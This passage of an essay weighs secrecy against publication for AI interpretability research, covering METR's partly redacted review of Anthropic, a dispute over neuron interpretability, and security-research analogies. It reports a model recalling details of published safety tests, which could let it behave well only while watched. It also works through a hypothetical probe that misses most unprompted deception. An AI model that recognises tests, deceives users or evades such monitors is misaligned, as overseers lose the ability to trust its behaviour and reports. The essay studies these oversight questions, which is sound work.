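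Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, reached a similar position a few weeks later. They knew of very few cases in which studying the inside of a particular network had made models more capable, but suspected this was because interpretability did not yet work well. They recommended showing the riskier findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that a few publication decisions would matter far more than all the others, so a researcher cannot infer much about the risk of the next paper from several harmless ones.

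The study of scientists cut off by the First World War suggests that the benefits of openness are just as concentrated, since most of the harm came from losing access to a small amount of excellent work. If the findings a company most wants to hide are also the ones other researchers most need, secrecy will tend to do the most harm where it has the most benefit.

There is some evidence that interpretability can make models more capable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists examples to defend the field. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of seeing what an image classifier responds to, and it helped them build a better one. The discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, later led to improvements in a rival type of model. Potts finds it harder to name a success in safety. When OpenAI's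 GPT-4o became extremely flattering, the company noticed from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without examining the model's internal activity. These examples suggest that publishing interpretability findings has real but modest dangers and real but modest benefits for safety.

One commenter on Soares's essay objects that he treats interpretability as a search for a few big insights. Much of the work, the commenter argues, is building software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. Another commenter passes on an argument for more caution: as models grow, trial and error becomes more expensive, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

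Other critics of withholding point out that far more people work on making AI capable than on understanding it, so a published finding should help the smaller field proportionally more. They also question choosing a project whose results are too dangerous to publish when safer projects are available. That is reasonable advice, but it does not help a researcher who discovers something dangerous by accident.

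The worry about safety tests has more direct evidence. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes brought up details from fictional scenarios in the company's published safety experiments, including an invented chicken producer called Jones Foods. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Authors can add a "canary string", a distinctive sequence of characters that marks a document for AI companies to leave out of their training data. But each company has to choose to filter out documents that contain the string, and people also discuss the tests on other websites without copying it.

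### What the companies publish

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, argues both for sharing interpretability research and for profiting from it. He wants the whole scientific community to work on the subject, and favours a law requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also writes that Anthropic will try to gain a "unique advantage" from it in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who dislike this should invest more in interpretability themselves.

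Anthropic has kept publishing. Anthropic (2025) released a separate paper on the method the same day as the study containing the rhyme finding. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and two smaller groups, EleutherAI and Decode, then worked together to replicate and extend the method. Anthropic's interpretability team posts its work on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists further studies from the autumn of 2025, including one on whether language models can report on their own internal states. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of that page, includes a July 2026 paper which found that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger volume of processing that it cannot report on or reason with.

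These papers describe models whose weights are secret, so outsiders can apply the methods to other models but cannot repeat the experiments. The companies also keep some results to themselves. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying "strategic" papers in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses their models found. Outsiders cannot tell how many interpretability findings the companies have withheld or whether the published ones are typical.

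The companies sometimes show selected outsiders more. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, test internal models and read private evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its public report.

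### A public dispute about neurons

A dispute from autumn 2026 shows what outsiders can do when both the claim and the models are public. It concerns neurons, the simplest units in a network, each of which produces a number called its activation. For years most specialists thought individual neurons in language models were nearly useless for interpretability, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Their main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to mix them. Amodei's essay describes the vast majority of neurons as an incoherent mixture. Researchers therefore trained separate tools to untangle the mixture into features, such as the 30 million used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

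Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was largely a misreading, partly his own. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, found a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there so that later neurons could retrieve it, and the example became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, says no later neuron retrieves the car and, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example of the right kind.

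If he is right, open research took more than six years to correct an influential mistake about a small, much-studied model, and one of the people who made the mistake corrected it. Critics had no test with a result as clear as a codebreaker's recovery of a key, and publication alone evidently doesn't make up for the lack of one.

The public response to Cammarata's essay was quick and partly hostile. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

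More detailed work soon followed, all of it on open-weight models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata also worked on, appeared on 10 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a different approach, looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. Five days later, a group with no apparent connection to either company posted a challenge, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which applied one of Goodfire's measures to 23 open models.

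That measure is the number of neurons a model needs at each token. To find it, researchers switch off the weakest neurons until the model's prediction error, called its loss, has risen by 2.9%, then count those that remain. The table gives the main results, which are not directly comparable because the measures differ.

| Work | Models | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neurons with one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately | About 90% |
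| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons needed at each token, leaving out a part of the network that is always on | 7.8% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |
| inneratom-ai | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the always-on part included | Neurons needed at each token | 12% |
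| inneratom-ai | Gemma 3, smallest and largest versions | Neurons needed at each token | 37.9% and 21.5% |

The Anthropic study supports Cammarata's general view with a different method. The outside group found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. Goodfire's paper could not have shown this, because its figures for this measure came from a single model. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a complete explanation of what the model does with one token gets longer as models grow. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim but says it will do so next, and it has asked Goodfire to point out any mistakes.

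All this took less than two months, whereas the published checks on the rhyme finding did not appear until 2026, the year after Anthropic announced it. Cammarata's essay attracted far more attention, which probably explains much of the difference, but the critics also had the same models as the authors. They could not extend their checks to the most widely used models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but regrets that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

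### Evidence that only METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing material that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is much the same reason Soares gave, although the assessment was not about interpretability.

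Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models.

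Readers can see METR's conclusion and how uncertain it is, but they cannot examine much of the evidence. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it listed the important items it could not discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and more readers would be most useful for evidence of that kind. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is consistent with wanting to slow down a dangerous technology and with wanting to stay ahead of competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

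METR's access exposed a difference that the public could not have found. In a public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

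In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report, issued in February, did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied private evidence that included an internal review of the report and details of the survey.

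A small group of outsiders can therefore find real problems in secret work if they are allowed to publish their disagreement. A company could offer the same terms to people who check its interpretability findings. But if METR misreads the redacted evidence, nobody else outside Anthropic can correct the mistake.

### What computer security can teach

Hall and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from computer security, where researchers spent decades persuading companies that hiding a design is a poor way to protect it. They draw three parallels:

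- Security engineers cannot describe every way a complex system might fail, so they write down which attacks a system resists and which it does not. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers say much more about what their methods guarantee than about what they leave out.
- Software companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, and many now pay them. AI companies' terms of use still discourage much of the testing that outsiders would need to do.
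- Few users can judge an encryption system, and many have no choice about using one, so they depend on public standards and independent tests. Most users of AI are in the same position.

Hall and colleagues address the objection that openness would expose trade secrets and discourage investment. They reply that software companies made the same complaint, and that greater openness does not appear to have crippled their industry. This reply is fair but limited, since software companies still keep a great deal secret.

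Some experts had long doubted that removing names from a dataset protected the people in it, but organisations kept publishing such "anonymised" data. They became more careful only after researchers identified individuals in datasets, including film-viewing histories from Netflix. People who doubt an explanation of a model often have no comparable demonstration, only arguments, which were not enough to change practice with anonymised data.

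Hall and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. A program's design is separate from its users' private data, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which the developer may be unable to publish. It is also less clear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model reveals private text from its training data, the finder might need to warn the developer, the owner of the text and the people it describes, whose interests may conflict. Flaws in models can be harder to repair than flaws in programs, and Hall and colleagues cite a suggestion that this might make biosecurity a better comparison.

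The most important difference for interpretability is that publishing a measure can make it less useful. When people know that a decision depends on a measurement, they find ways to improve the result without improving what it stands for. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security research. The worry about models that recognise safety tests is a specific case of this problem.

Kerckhoffs's principle may still offer a partial solution. A company could publish how a safety test works but keep the particular scenarios secret, like a cipher's key, and write new ones if they leak. Critics could then examine the method. This would fail if knowing the method were enough to evade the test, and nobody has shown how often that is true.

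### How closely the historical cases fit

A closed group is more likely to notice its mistakes when its results have a clear test. If GCHQ or the NSA breaks a cipher, it can read the messages, so it needs no outsider to confirm the break. An explanation of a model rarely has such a test. Sharkey and colleagues suggest practising on models whose inner workings researchers already partly understand. Amodei describes a similar exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can also help an auditor find behaviours that researchers have hidden in open models.

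These exercises are useful, but a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. The success of secret codebreaking therefore probably makes interpretability research kept inside companies look safer than it is. Such research is more like polygraph testing, where examiners seldom learn that they have missed a liar.

Replication is also harder than in cryptography. Anyone with a cipher's specification can attack it, but most interpretability experiments need the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights secret gives up most outside replication, even if it publishes every finding. If it withholds the finding too, it loses the remaining benefits, which are criticism of the reasoning and attempts to find the same mechanism in other models. The follow-ups to the rhyme finding show that these benefits can be valuable.

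Open-weight models can partly replace the secret ones. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, so outsiders are no longer limited to small models. If an open model contains the mechanism that a company found in its own model, outsiders can test the company's claim there. They can also discover the mechanism themselves, in which case secrecy would not keep it from competitors for long. But a failed search would be inconclusive, because planning at the end of a line appeared only in the larger open models, and a company's private design may differ in ways outsiders don't know about.

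At least three large AI companies, several smaller firms and many academics work on interpretability, whereas the United States has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons and can check each other's work. In interpretability, another group is therefore more likely to discover a finding that one keeps secret. The Corson report recommended restricting research only if no unfriendly country could obtain the technology elsewhere, and few interpretability findings would pass a similar test.

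Having many rivals helps less if they all think alike. Amodei worked with Olah at Google and OpenAI before they started Anthropic, and Cammarata worked with Olah on the image model. The field's belief in superposition owed a lot to a few people who had worked together, and it spread to companies that compete fiercely. Los Alamos and Livermore disagree in useful ways because they use different computer programs and physical models. AI companies that use the same tools and hire from the same small group would have fewer of these disagreements.

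How long a finding should stay secret depends on the reason for hiding it. A trick that makes models more capable is worth hiding only until competitors find it. The scenarios in a safety test should stay secret for as long as anyone uses the test. Secrecy based on Soares's concern has no obvious end date, because it would last until people know how to use a deep understanding of AI safely. Kantrowitz's warning about decay applies most to this third kind of secrecy. For the other two, a company could set a publication date in advance, as Project Zero does, and extend it only for a stated reason.

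Even a short delay in publishing now matters more than it used to. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in six months as they did in a year during 2024 and 2025. A company that waits six months to publish a finding may have already replaced the model that outsiders are asked to check.

AI agents may reduce a closed group's need for outside readers. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent help choose which neurons to use. A company could have thousands of agents criticise a secret paper, and an agency could do the same with a secret cipher. This would help most with mistakes that any careful reader could catch, which closed groups often miss because they have too few readers.

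Agents would help much less with mistakes they all share. In the earlier illustration, extra readers did not help with a shared blind spot, and a thousand copies of one model may be even more alike than colleagues from one university. Cammarata gives an example of an automated tool that labelled a neuron for the *Titanic* as also having unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool would have missed this however many times it was run, because it used only the preceding text.

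A company could reduce this problem by using agents from several developers, although these were trained on much of the same literature. It would also need people to check the agents' findings, and checking is already the slow part of AI cryptanalysis. An agent also cannot make the company act on what it finds. At Livermore, colleagues had found the fault in the X-ray laser measurements long before the laboratory corrected its results, and an agent's warning would be just as easy to ignore.

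### A deception detector with a hidden flaw

To see how these differences combine, suppose a company wants to be alerted when its best model, which it has not released, deceives a user. Its researchers collect thousands of answers, half of them from conversations in which the model was instructed to lie. They train a probe on the model's internal activity to distinguish the two halves. On new examples of the same kind, the probe catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers.

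The flaw is that every lie in the data followed an instruction to lie. The probe has learned to recognise the instruction, and it catches only 10% of cases where the model deceives a user without being told to. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so an experienced researcher would know this could happen.

The company now runs the detector on 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive and none follow an instruction to lie. The detector flags 10 of the deceptive answers and about 1,000 honest ones. Staff investigate the flagged answers, confirm that 10 are deceptive, and conclude that the detector works and deception is rare, without ever looking at the other 90 deceptive answers.

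Under full secrecy, the company's best hope of finding the flaw is that a colleague reads the training data and notices the instructions. Compartmentalisation would make this less likely, because the staff who respond to alarms might never see the data. A separate team could also expose the flaw by training a model to deceive without being told to, but only if the team didn't copy the original approach. Agents asked to repeat the validation would get 95% again. If nobody found the flaw, the company might learn of it only after a deception had done visible harm. It might also train a detector for its next model on the same data and repeat the flaw.

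If the company shares the work with rivals, one of them can train the same kind of detector on its own model. The rival's testers may have saved examples of deception that nobody requested, and the detector would fail badly on these. The test could take a few weeks, and neither company would have to reveal its weights. However, the rival might attribute the failure to differences between the two models, or might prefer not to help a competitor. The companies would need to agree beforehand to report failures to each other, and they would catch nothing if they had all used the same training data.

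If the company published the paper after six months, outside readers would probably find the flaw soon afterward, but the company would already have relied on the detector for half a year. It could shorten that period by letting a few outside referees read the paper at the start of the delay, much as journal referees could read papers while the NSA reviewed them.

If the company publishes immediately, a critic can suspect a problem from the description of the training data alone, and anyone with an open model could test that suspicion within days. A failure on the open model would not prove that the detector fails on the company's own model, as the follow-ups to the rhyme finding showed. But the critic could send the company a set of conversations likely to produce unprompted deception. If the company agreed to run them and publish the detector's score, that would settle the question without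 releasing any weights.

Immediate publication also carries the most risk. Future models may train on the detector's description, and someone who wants a model to deceive users would learn what the detector looks for. These risks might justify delaying publication of a detector that worked. This one missed 90% of the deception it was built to catch, so secrecy would have protected very little, but the company couldn't have known that when it decided whether to publish.
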